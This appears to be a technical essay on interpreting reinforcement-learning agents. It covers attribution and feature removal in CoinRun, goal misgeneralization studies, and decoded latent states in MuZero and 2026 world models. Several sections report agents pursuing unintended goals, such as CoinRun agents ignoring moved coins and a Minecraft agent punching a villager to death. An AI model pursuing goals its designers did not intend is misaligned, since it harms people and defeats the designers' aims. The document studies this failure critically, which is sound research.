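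Instead of scoring pixels, the team scored the activations of a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers. At each position in the frame, this layer has 32 numbers, called channels. Let A(x) be the layer's activations for frame x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The team applied integrated gradients from this layer onwards, with activations of zero as the baseline:

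score = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

A positive score means that an activation raised the agent's estimate of its chances.

This gives too many scores for a person to read, so the team collected scores from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was a direction in the layer, or a weighted mix of its 32 channels, though one channel usually dominated.

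The researchers labeled a direction by looking at the patches of game frames that activated it most strongly. If the patches showed coins, they called it the coin feature. Such labels can be incomplete. For example, the coin feature also responded strongly to the corner square that indicated that the agent was running right at full speed.

The features helped explain some odd changes in the agent's value estimate. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

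### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws and enemies

The team then tested two of the labels by removing the features. If v is a feature's direction, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. With v = (1, 0), for example, it turns (3, 5) into (0, 5). They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that nothing later in the network received the feature. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted what caused it to fail:

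| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is strong evidence that the agent used both features to avoid hazards. Each edit greatly increased the expected failures and had little effect on most others. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, probably because enemies can turn around.

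The last row shows that the agent must have had ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw feature. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by about 12, less than 40% as much. The team tried repeating the removal, but couldn't get much beyond 50% of the effect of invisibility without damaging the agent's other abilities.

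They didn't report a similar edit for the coin. Counting failures on ordinary levels would have been a poor test of the coin feature anyway, because an agent that can't detect coins but always runs right will still reach the coin. The edits therefore confirm that hazards affected the agent's actions, but don't show whether the coin did.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers also tested the 2020 team's published agent, and it did the same.

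Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The agents had earned reward only by getting the coin, so a faulty reward was not the cause.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a normally trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got the coin in 55.50%. A caption in the paper describes this baseline as "always go right", which leaves out the jumps.

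With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't show that the trained agent was seeking the coin, because it was also better at staying alive, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. A fairer comparison would be with the same trained agent when the coin is invisible. Armstrong and colleagues looked at individual runs instead. In one, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

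### What the attribution showed about the coin and the wall

On ordinary levels, the 2020 team's method had clearly attributed increases in the value estimate to the coin. When Koch and his collaborators applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, they generally no longer found positive attribution to the coin. The features also became harder to label. One feature had clearly picked out coins on ordinary levels, but on the new levels coins appeared in the example patches for several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive.

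The lead developer of the tools replied with several reasons for caution. The agent had been trained on the original CoinRun, but the new levels came from a later version without the speed squares, so more had changed than the coin's position. Koch and his collaborators had also used the new levels to find the feature directions and calculate the scores. If the old coin direction still had a small effect there, the factorization could have left it out because other patterns were stronger. Finding the directions on ordinary levels and scoring them on the new ones would avoid this problem.

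If the coin's credit really did fall, the early layers might have responded less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might have given the same response less weight. The developer thought both probably contributed.

To illustrate the first possibility, suppose a feature equals min(C, W), where C is 1 if a coin is visible and W is 1 if there is a wall beside it. On ordinary levels, this feature responds whenever a coin comes into view beside a wall, so someone looking at the strongest examples would label it "coin". The value estimate might rise every time the feature responds, and attribution would correctly show this. When the coin moves away from the wall, the feature falls to zero. We don't know whether the real coin feature worked like this, though the background shape that activated it was next to a wall.

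In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues report a more direct test, which compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps alone suggested the wall mattered more, but couldn't rule out some role for the coin.

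In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the coin closer to a CoinRun agent's output. They trained a helper program to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert that could get moved coins. A helper that received the game's images called in the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper that received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer did so 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one. This second helper seemed to respond to ledges instead.

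Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the helper was rewarded for good results and may have found ledges easier to use than a faint trace of the coin. A probe trained to detect coins would be a better test. Still, their result is consistent with an agent that detects the coin in its middle layers and mostly discards that information before choosing an action.

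### Why a valued coin need not be a pursued coin

During training, PPO uses the value estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. But when the trained agent plays, it picks actions from the policy alone.

A coin could therefore raise the value estimate without affecting the agent's moves, just as the score could in the toy Pong agent. On ordinary levels no one would notice, because the coin is always to the right.

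Koch and colleagues showed that the policy and the value estimate can disagree in a real agent. They made the end wall permeable, so the agent could walk through it. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, the value estimate had learned to respond to the wall, and neither had learned that the coin was the goal.

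Even a value estimate that has learned the right rule is limited evidence of how the agent will act. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They added and removed diamonds and pickaxes without changing anything else in the scene. In 95.61% of cases, the value estimate was highest when both were present, as it should be.

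But this test concerns only the value estimate. The same agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of games, and it ended 69.0% of its games by walking into lava. Dying this way didn't reduce its reward, but starving would have. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for death, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

### Cues that always coincide

The Crafter agent could learn the rule because it often came across diamonds when it had no pickaxe. During the CoinRun agent's training, the coin was always near the end of the level, so the agent couldn't learn from its rewards whether they depended on the coin or on reaching the end.

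The 2020 team gave an example of how this affects attribution. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network can divide this rise between the coin and the wall in many ways. The first two rows below are the team's, and the third is a more extreme case:

| Coin's effect on the estimate | Wall's effect | Coin and wall together | Coin alone |
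|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

All three networks make the same predictions in training, so training gives no reason to prefer one over another. Attribution can tell them apart, which is an advantage over watching the agent play ordinary levels. But a score of +3 for the coin doesn't mean the network learned the coin was the goal. The network may have ended up with this split between the coin and the wall by accident, and the wall's negative score may only be correcting for the coin's positive one.

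In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal, such as reaching the corner of a maze, is also optimal for the true goal, such as reaching the cheese. Such a level gives no training signal against pursuing the substitute goal.

A few training levels that separate the goals may not be enough to prevent the agent from learning the wrong one. If total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels separate the goals, a policy that gets all of those wrong loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward could therefore produce that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can exist, but not that training will find it.

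Slightly varying the coin's position during training can help a lot. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent skipped it in test runs roughly a third as often as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

The 2020 team found that agents trained on 100 levels finished only 62% to 64% of new ones, and two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the agents' features as interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, the agents finished 99% of new levels, and the ratings rose to between 70% and 96%. The team suggested that recognisable features tend to form when training is varied enough. But the levels varied only in layout, and the coin was always at the end, so an agent could have clear, well-labelled features and still pursue the wrong goal.

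When training doesn't settle which cue an agent should follow, the outcome depends on details that are hard to predict. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, so it was following colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of different colours and shapes, and found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features.

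*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its goal. The preference also varied with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other chance events in training. A correct explanation of one agent may therefore not apply to another with the same design and training levels.

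Armstrong and colleagues had a person resolve the ambiguity. Their algorithm used levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there, to produce two possible goals, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. The person chose between images illustrating these goals. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary to the company that ran the test, so other researchers can't easily check it. But the approach makes sense, since something had to supply the missing information about which goal was intended.

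### A villager mistaken for a tree

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from rewards. It normally starts a game by finding a tree and punching the trunk to collect wood. In ordinary play, a brown upright shape under green leaves is nearly always a tree trunk.

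The researchers replaced a tree trunk with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible blocks to keep the villager still. In roughly 30% of runs, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but it could also be described as a recognition error, since the agent may still have been trying to collect wood. The scene was contrived, but VPT also sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves in ordinary villages. Those villagers ran away, and VPT stopped attacking them.

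Gradient saliency maps gave little warning of this. The maps passed the randomization tests, and when VPT was chopping wood they highlighted the tree, as expected. When VPT faced both a real tree and the villager under leaves, they highlighted the real tree slightly more. Jucys and colleagues reasoned that vision models often recognise objects by misleading cues, then built the scene and found the problem.

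## Adding an image decoder to MuZero

The heat maps and feature labels so far describe how an agent responds to a frame it received. An agent with a world model also computes latent states for situations that haven't happened yet, and a decoder can turn those states into images. A row of these images looks like a storyboard of the agent's plan. MuZero is a useful test of this impression because it plans well without producing images.

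### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three networks:

- The encoder h turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
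- The prediction network f turns any latent state into a policy and a value estimate: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. It starts from s⁰ and follows promising actions through g until it reaches a state it hasn't visited. It then gets a value for that state from f and averages it into the estimates for the actions that led there. Each such pass is called a *simulation*. The search favours actions that have a high estimated value, have a high probability under the policy, and have seldom been tried. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent picks a move according to how often the search tried each one. The search uses the game's frames only at the start, when h computes s⁰ from them.

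During training, MuZero replays stretches of real games, predicts five steps ahead, and compares its predictions with what happened:

L_μ = Σₖ (policy error + value error + reward error) + a small penalty on large weights.

No term in this sum measures whether the model captures the game's appearance. If two frames differ only in the colour of the border, MuZero can give them the same latent state without increasing its loss. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows more formally that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a loss that penalises wrong value predictions for the agent's policy. A model can achieve a low loss on both without keeping enough detail to redraw the screen.

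Dreamer's policy also learns from predicted latent states instead of images, as *Dream to Control* (2019) describes, but a decoder helps shape those latent states during training. MuZero doesn't include a decoder, so someone has to add one.

MuZero's latent states can still contain a lot of information about the game. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The latent state had only four numbers, but it preserved most of the layout of the car's possible positions and speeds.

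They also found that the latent state g predicted for a later moment was usually quite different from the one h computed when that moment arrived. A decoder trained only on h's latent states might therefore produce a meaningless image from a predicted state that works well for planning.

### Five games with and without a decoder

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero and trained everything together. Their loss was

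L = L_μ + λ_d L_d + λ_c L_c.

L_d measures how far the decoded images are from the real frames, for the current moment and each of the five predicted steps. L_c is a *state-consistency* loss, which pushes the latent state g predicts towards the one h computes from the real frame. The weights λ_d and λ_c set how much each extra loss counts.

They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), and three Atari games. For comparison, they also trained agents with λ_d set to zero and everything else unchanged. This isolates the effect of the decoder, since the Atari agents had the consistency loss in both cases.

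| Game | λ_d | λ_c | Result with decoder | Result without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1 | 0 | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo |
| Gomoku | 1 | 0 | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo |
| Breakout | 25 | 1 | 358.9 points | 383.2 points |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 25 | 1 | 4,528.7 points | 3,732.8 points |
| Pong | 25 | 1 | 19.65 points | 20.07 points |

In the board games, the two agents played each other 200 times. The agent without a decoder had a fixed rating of 1,000 Elo. The Go agent with a decoder had a rating of 1,089, which means it scored about 62% against the agent without one.

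Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder had no significant effect on play overall. That seems fair, but the results are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect. When they varied the two weights in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. Chance differences between training runs could easily produce an 89-point gain in Go or hide a similar loss.

### Blurry futures and a missing ball

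For positions like those late in training, the decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate. The Atari frames were mostly recognisable, but the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. For positions from early in training, which the finished agents rarely reached, the decoder drew stones that weren't there and left out bricks.

The decoded images got worse as the model predicted further ahead. In the board games, they were good for the first few steps but blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, the scores blurred, and small or moving objects such as the paddle, ghosts and ball were often blurry or wrong. Training covered only five predicted steps. When Guei and colleagues plotted whole games as paths, the decoded board games stayed close to the real ones even when the model predicted everything from the opening position. The decoded Atari games stayed close only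 when the model received a real frame five steps earlier.

The missing Breakout ball, which Guei and colleagues list among "minor errors", is the most informative error in the study. The ball was missing even when the decoder worked from the current frame, with no prediction involved. Yet this agent averaged about 359 points, which would be hard to do without any information about the ball. Most likely, the latent state contained the ball's position in some form and the decoder failed to draw it. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error.

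An overseer who took the picture literally would conclude that the agent couldn't see the ball.

The Breakout experiments with different weights also gave no sign that better pictures improve play. The decoded frames were mostly incorrect with λ_d at 1 or 15, and much better at 25 or 35. The four agents with the worse pictures averaged 367 points, and the four with the better pictures averaged 354. That gap is too small to suggest that better pictures hurt play.

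### Does the search use what the pictures show?

To study planning, Guei and colleagues decoded the latent states in one of MuZero's Gomoku search trees. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions but blurry for impossible ones, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or a move made after the game had ended. MuZero's search reaches such positions because nothing inside the tree enforces the rules. A reader could easily take the decoded images for a record of the agent thinking through its moves.

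In one branch, Black had already won and White then completed five in a row. The decoded image was blurry, but the value estimate still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, value estimates stayed accurate for about ten predicted steps past the end of the game. A blurry image can therefore accompany an accurate value estimate, and the search uses the estimate, not the image.

Guei and colleagues infer that MuZero plays well despite inaccurate predictions because planning corrects the errors. Their main evidence is that the search averages many value estimates. If the true value of each of four successive positions is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, each prediction is off by 0.1 or 0.2, but their average is exactly right. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps made the error much smaller.

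Averaging only helps if some predictions are too high and others too low. If all four predictions were 0.2 too high, the average would be too. Pong looked more like this, as averaging over more steps made little difference. A constant error may still be harmless, because raising the value of every move equally doesn't change which one is best. Guei and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the search converges on the best move, but it assumes that the average error shrinks to zero.

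More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, perhaps because errors built up faster than averaging could remove them.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) suggest another reason why MuZero copes with a poor model. They compared the rewards it predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The errors were larger for longer sequences and for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. The policy steers the search towards familiar moves, where the model's predictions are more accurate. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

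Even with the guidance, planning in Breakout did no better than following the policy without search. But for this test they had replaced the value estimates at the ends of the search paths with the results of random play inside the model. In the unmodified agents, planning beat the policy alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the dynamics network than about the whole agent, but it makes me doubt that averaging is the full explanation.

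Decoded futures can also explain less about an agent's actions when the agent needs less search. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero with search and then had it act without any. On a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero, it scored 92.5 in Ms. Pac-Man and 55.5 in 9×9 Go. The Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned from search to play nearly as well without it. Decoded images of its search tree might accurately show what the model predicted and still explain little about why the agent turned left.

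De Vries and colleagues came closer to testing the predicted states through behaviour. They "blindfolded" their MountainCar agents, which then had to act on predicted latent states between occasional real observations. In a single run, the agents still solved the task with only one real observation every ten steps, so the predicted states must have contained enough information to act on. But the test didn't involve decoded images, and it doesn't show which parts of the latent state mattered.

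Guei and colleagues did not show that the search relies on what the images depict. They measured how accurate the images and values were, and how well the agent played, but never changed the depicted content to see whether the agent's move changed. To test this, someone could edit the latent state so that a Gomoku stone appears on a different point, then run the search again. Researchers have done similar experiments on other planning agents.

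### A decoder changes the agent it is meant to explain

When a decoder trained jointly with MuZero reconstructs a frame badly, training adjusts the encoder and the dynamics network as well as the decoder. The finished agent therefore has different weights from one trained without a decoder, and possibly a different latent state. Without a decoder, the toy Pong agent might store only the ball's position b. With joint training, it might also store the score s, because that would reduce the reconstruction error. The decoded scoreboard would then accurately reflect what the jointly trained agent stores, but not what the original agent stores.

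This is a serious problem for someone who wants to explain an existing agent by training a copy with a decoder. It matters less if people will use the agent with the decoder, because the decoded image then comes from the agent being explained, although the policy may still ignore much of what the image shows. Using that agent is more attractive if the decoder doesn't make it perform worse, and the evidence on this is mixed.

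Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments. Two were games played from images, Sokoban and a small version of Pac-Man. In the other three, the agent controlled a simulated body and received numbers instead of images, so the decoder reconstructed those numbers. Final performance was mostly unchanged, rapid learning began sooner in four of the five, and the researchers judged the model to be slightly more accurate.

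The one large exception was in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. One variant, which used search to learn but not to choose its actions, earned essentially no reward without the reconstruction loss but started earning rewards with it. A decoder can therefore determine whether an agent learns a task.

Agents with similar scores can have different latent states. In de Vries and colleagues' MountainCar experiments, adding a decoder loss brought the predicted latent states closer to the ones computed from real observations. Agents trained with this loss learned faster but reached the same final performance as those trained without it.

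Two studies from 2026 found opposite effects. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for planning without reconstruction and fitted a decoder only to visualise its latent states. The model succeeded 96% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block, compared with 86% when they added a reconstruction loss to the training. Results varied between training runs (standard deviations of about 3 and 8 points), so the size of the drop is uncertain.

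Maes and colleagues suggest that reconstruction makes the model encode visual details that don't matter for control. Their planning method could be especially sensitive to this. It looks for actions that minimise

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of an image of the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the latent state records the block's position and the length of a shadow. Plan A puts the block exactly on target but leaves the shadow off by 2, which costs 0² + 2² = 4. Plan B misses the target by 1 but matches the shadow, which costs 1² + 0² = 1. The planner picks B. If the latent state had left out the shadow, A would have cost 0 and won.

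Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, found the reverse. They trained a small policy inside a world model to correct the series of actions that a large pretrained robot policy proposes from camera images and an instruction. The small policy improved less when they removed the decoder from the world model's training.

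Tang and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible because planning may work best with a compact latent state, while learning a policy may benefit from richer information about the scene. That could be right, and the shadow example fits the claim about planning. But the studies also used different tasks and decoders, and neither tested both planning and a learned policy with the same world model. For now, adding a decoder might help or hurt, so it is worth comparing the agent directly with and without one.

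In another experiment, Tang and colleagues did find that better images went with better behaviour. They trained three world models that all had decoders but learned to predict in different ways. Image quality is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the decoded images are closer to the real frames.

| How the world model learned to predict | Image quality over 100 steps | Robot's success rate |
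|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, from real latent states | 18.5 | 61.4% |
| From its own predictions, with only the last position in each window graded | 25.7 | 68.0% |
| From its own predictions, with every position graded | 27.9 | 71.2% |

The improvement had a different cause here than in Breakout, although the two results look like opposites. Guei and colleagues changed how much the pictures counted in training, whereas these world models learned to make better predictions, which probably improved both the pictures and the robot's behaviour. Tang and colleagues also fed the decoded images back to the large robot policy during practice. The policy did worse with the images than without them, and they think errors in the images were part of the reason.

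### What a wrong frame can mean

Suppose a decoded future in Pong has no ball. The model may have predicted the future wrongly, the decoder may have failed to draw a ball that the latent state encodes, or the latent state may omit the ball because the agent doesn't need it at that moment.

If the ball is missing from a predicted image, a sensible first check is to decode the latent state computed from the current frame. If the ball is missing there too, as in Breakout, the prediction isn't the cause. If it appears, the next step is to wait for the predicted moment and decode the latent state that the encoder computes from the real frame. A ball that appears in this image but not in the predicted one suggests that the dynamics network lost it. The mismatch de Vries and colleagues found makes it plausible, though, that the predicted state still contains the ball in a form the decoder handles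 badly.

If the policy and value estimates from the two latent states agree, the difference between the pictures probably doesn't matter much for the agent's current choice. If the estimates disagree, the faulty prediction could affect the search. Guei and colleagues measured these errors but reported them as averages over many games, and the averages don't show what went wrong in a particular frame.

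A blur can also be the decoder's best prediction when the true frame is uncertain. Suppose a ball of brightness 1 is equally likely to be in any of ten places on a black screen. If the decoder draws a bright ball in one of them, its expected squared error is 1.8, because it will usually draw a ball where there is none and miss the real one. If it draws no ball, the error is 1. If it draws a faint ball of brightness 0.1 in all ten places, the expected error is only 0.9. A decoder trained on squared error will therefore learn to draw ten faint balls, even though no real frame looks like that. The agent's value estimate may still be accurate if all ten positions are equally easy to reach.

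Probes can help show whether a detail is missing from a decoded image because the decoder is weak or because the latent state lacks it. When Maes and colleagues decoded predicted futures for a robot arm moving a cube, the images showed the overall scene but lost the angle of the arm's gripper. Their probes, which don't have to produce an image, also recovered the angle poorly. The correlation with the true angle was 0.21 at best, compared with 0.998 for the gripper's position. The images probably lost the angle because the latent state contained little usable information about it.

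It is harder to tell whether the agent needed the angle. DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, kept much more information about the angle (a correlation of 0.92) and did slightly better on the task than LeWorldModel. But the two models differ in many other ways. In a simpler navigation task with two rooms, probes recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, another world model, yet LeWorldModel planned worse.

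## How much of a decoded picture comes from the decoder

Two networks produce a decoded image. The agent's encoder determines what information the latent state holds, and the decoder turns that information into pixels, using regularities it learned from thousands of training frames. A viewer can't tell which network supplied a detail in the image, or which one lost a detail that is missing.

When researchers train a decoder together with the agent, as Guei and colleagues did with MuZero, the decoder at least helps shape the latent states it decodes. In 2026, several teams instead built planners that work entirely in latent space, then trained a decoder afterwards to visualize the states the planner predicts. These teams differ a lot in how much they conclude from the images.

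### LePlanner's two decoders

*LePlanner* describes a controller that proposes a series of actions, uses a frozen world model to predict the resulting latent state, and revises the actions to bring that state closer to the latent state of a goal image. The paper calls its decoder "strictly diagnostic", and none of the reported success rates depend on it.

The team trained one decoder for the two-room navigation task and another for PushT, the task with a T-shaped block. They compared each with the *average frame*, an image made by averaging the frames in the dataset. This image is the same whatever the latent state, so a decoder has to beat it for its pictures to be informative.

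Researchers often report image quality in decibels,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The two-room decoder reached 54.8 dB on new episodes. The last column below applies the same formula to the average frame.

| Test | Decoder's error | Average frame's error | Improvement | Average frame in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, new episodes | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 times | 27.1 |
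| PushT, frames held out from the same pool | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 7.1 times | 23.2 |
| PushT, fresh frames | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 3.7 times | 23.3 |

A decibel score means little without a baseline. In the two-room task, an image that can't show where the agent is still scores 27 dB, because most of the frame hardly changes.

Shuffling the latent states gives another baseline. A perfect decoder that receives the latent state of some other frame will draw that frame instead. On average, the error between two unrelated frames is twice the error from always drawing the average frame, so this decoder would score about 24 dB in the two-room task. If a real decoder scored no better, its pictures would give us almost no information about the frame in question, however clean they looked.

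The two PushT results differ because the team chose the test frames in different ways. Frames held out from the same pool probably include close neighbours of the training frames, which makes them easy to reconstruct. The error nearly doubled on fresh frames, which is why the team is cautious about blurry PushT images.

*LePlanner* also shows three images side by side for each stage of a plan: the real frame, the same frame encoded and decoded, and the decoded prediction. It attributes any difference between the first two images to the decoder, and any further difference in the prediction to the world model. The comparison is sensible, but either attribution could be wrong. A detail missing from the second image may have been dropped by the encoder. An error in the third may come from the decoder because, as with MuZero, it may draw a predicted latent state badly even if the agent can plan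 with it.

In one two-room episode, the prediction was accurate for the first block of five actions and then failed. The error measured directly in the latent state rose from 0.10 to about 1.85, which is evidence that the world model was at fault. The later blocks were incomplete, however, so their errors are not strictly comparable. According to the caption, the imagined agent got stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent went through the doorway and reached the goal. The main text instead attributes the failure to a predictor that crosses walls when it shouldn't. The paper therefore gives two incompatible descriptions of the failure, even though the decoder was nearly perfect. An overseer who took the imagined frames as a forecast would have expected the agent to get stuck.

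### Leaving out the ball

A decoder can score well and still omit the one thing the agent most needs. Suppose a white ball covers eight pixels of a black 84-by-84-pixel frame, and the decoder leaves it out but draws everything else perfectly. Each of the eight pixels has a squared error of 1, so

MSE = 8 / 7,056 ≈ 0.0011, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(7,056 / 8) ≈ 29.5 dB.

A decoder that omits the ball would score slightly better than the PushT decoder does on fresh frames (which works out at 28.9 dB). A decoder that drew the ball but got the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.04 would have a squared error of 0.0016 and score only 28.0 dB. Training on squared error would therefore favour the decoder that omits the ball.

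Comparing with the average frame doesn't solve this. Suppose changes in the bricks and the score give the average frame an error of 0.02, and the missing ball adds 0.0011. A decoder that reproduces everything except the ball then has an error of 0.0011, about 19 times lower than the average frame's. That is a much larger margin than the PushT decoder's. This is probably how the ball went missing from the decoded frames of Guei and colleagues' Breakout agent.

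Measuring the important objects separately helps. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) argue that an encoder trained on pixel error often captures pixel-level details instead of the underlying state of the game. Their benchmark uses probes to predict that state directly, including the ball's coordinates, and scores small objects as a separate category. A probe that can't locate the ball gets a low score in that category, however few pixels the ball covers.

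### Filling in what is likely

A decoder can also draw things that the latent state doesn't contain. Suppose a robot's camera shows a warning lamp that is lit in 95% of the decoder's training frames, and the robot's latent state holds no information about the lamp. The decoder minimises its squared error by always drawing the lamp at 95% brightness. An overseer who looked at the picture would wrongly think that the robot had registered a lit lamp or, when the lamp was off, that the robot had misperceived it.

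Decoders that generate realistic images can invent much more. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Both translate the scan into features that summarise an image, then pass those features to a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic pictures. The methods' results on a standard dataset had looked impressive.

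Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the test scans, separately for each small region of the brain, so that the scans no longer corresponded to the images. One of the methods still produced convincing pictures. Following its published procedure, they had generated five images and kept the one most similar to the true image, so the selection itself used information about the true image. The dataset also made guessing easier, because its images fell into only about 40 kinds of scene, such as giraffes or tennis, and the test images closely resembled the training images.

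On a dataset with less overlap, both methods drew realistic scenes when people had looked at plain geometric shapes, while an older and simpler method reproduced the shapes fairly faithfully. Even when the researchers gave the generators the true features of each image, so that no error could come from the scan, the pictures showed the right kind of thing but didn't look like the original. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the impressive results were mostly a blend of classification and hallucination, in which the scan helps pick a familiar category and the generator makes up the rest.

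LePlanner's decoder is much simpler than a diffusion model, but a decoder trained on frames from a single task can still learn a lot about what those frames usually contain. One way to test for this is to change something the decoder would otherwise guess. If someone paints the PushT block red and the decoded block keeps its usual colour, the colour in the picture probably doesn't come from the latent state. The test requires some red blocks in the training frames, because otherwise the decoder may be unable to draw them.

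### Reconstructions offered as evidence of focus

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) draws much stronger conclusions from reconstructions. Pandev trained five kinds of agent on CoinRun and collected the frames each one encountered. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, then learned to compress each agent's frames into 32 numbers and redraw the frames from those numbers.

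The redrawn frames were clear for two agents that received extra reward for exploring and blurry for a DQN agent. The paper describes the clear frames as a sign of "strong internal state representations" and the blurry frames as a sign of underdeveloped or noisy representations. It presents the images as showing how the agents' latent spaces differ in "fidelity and focus".

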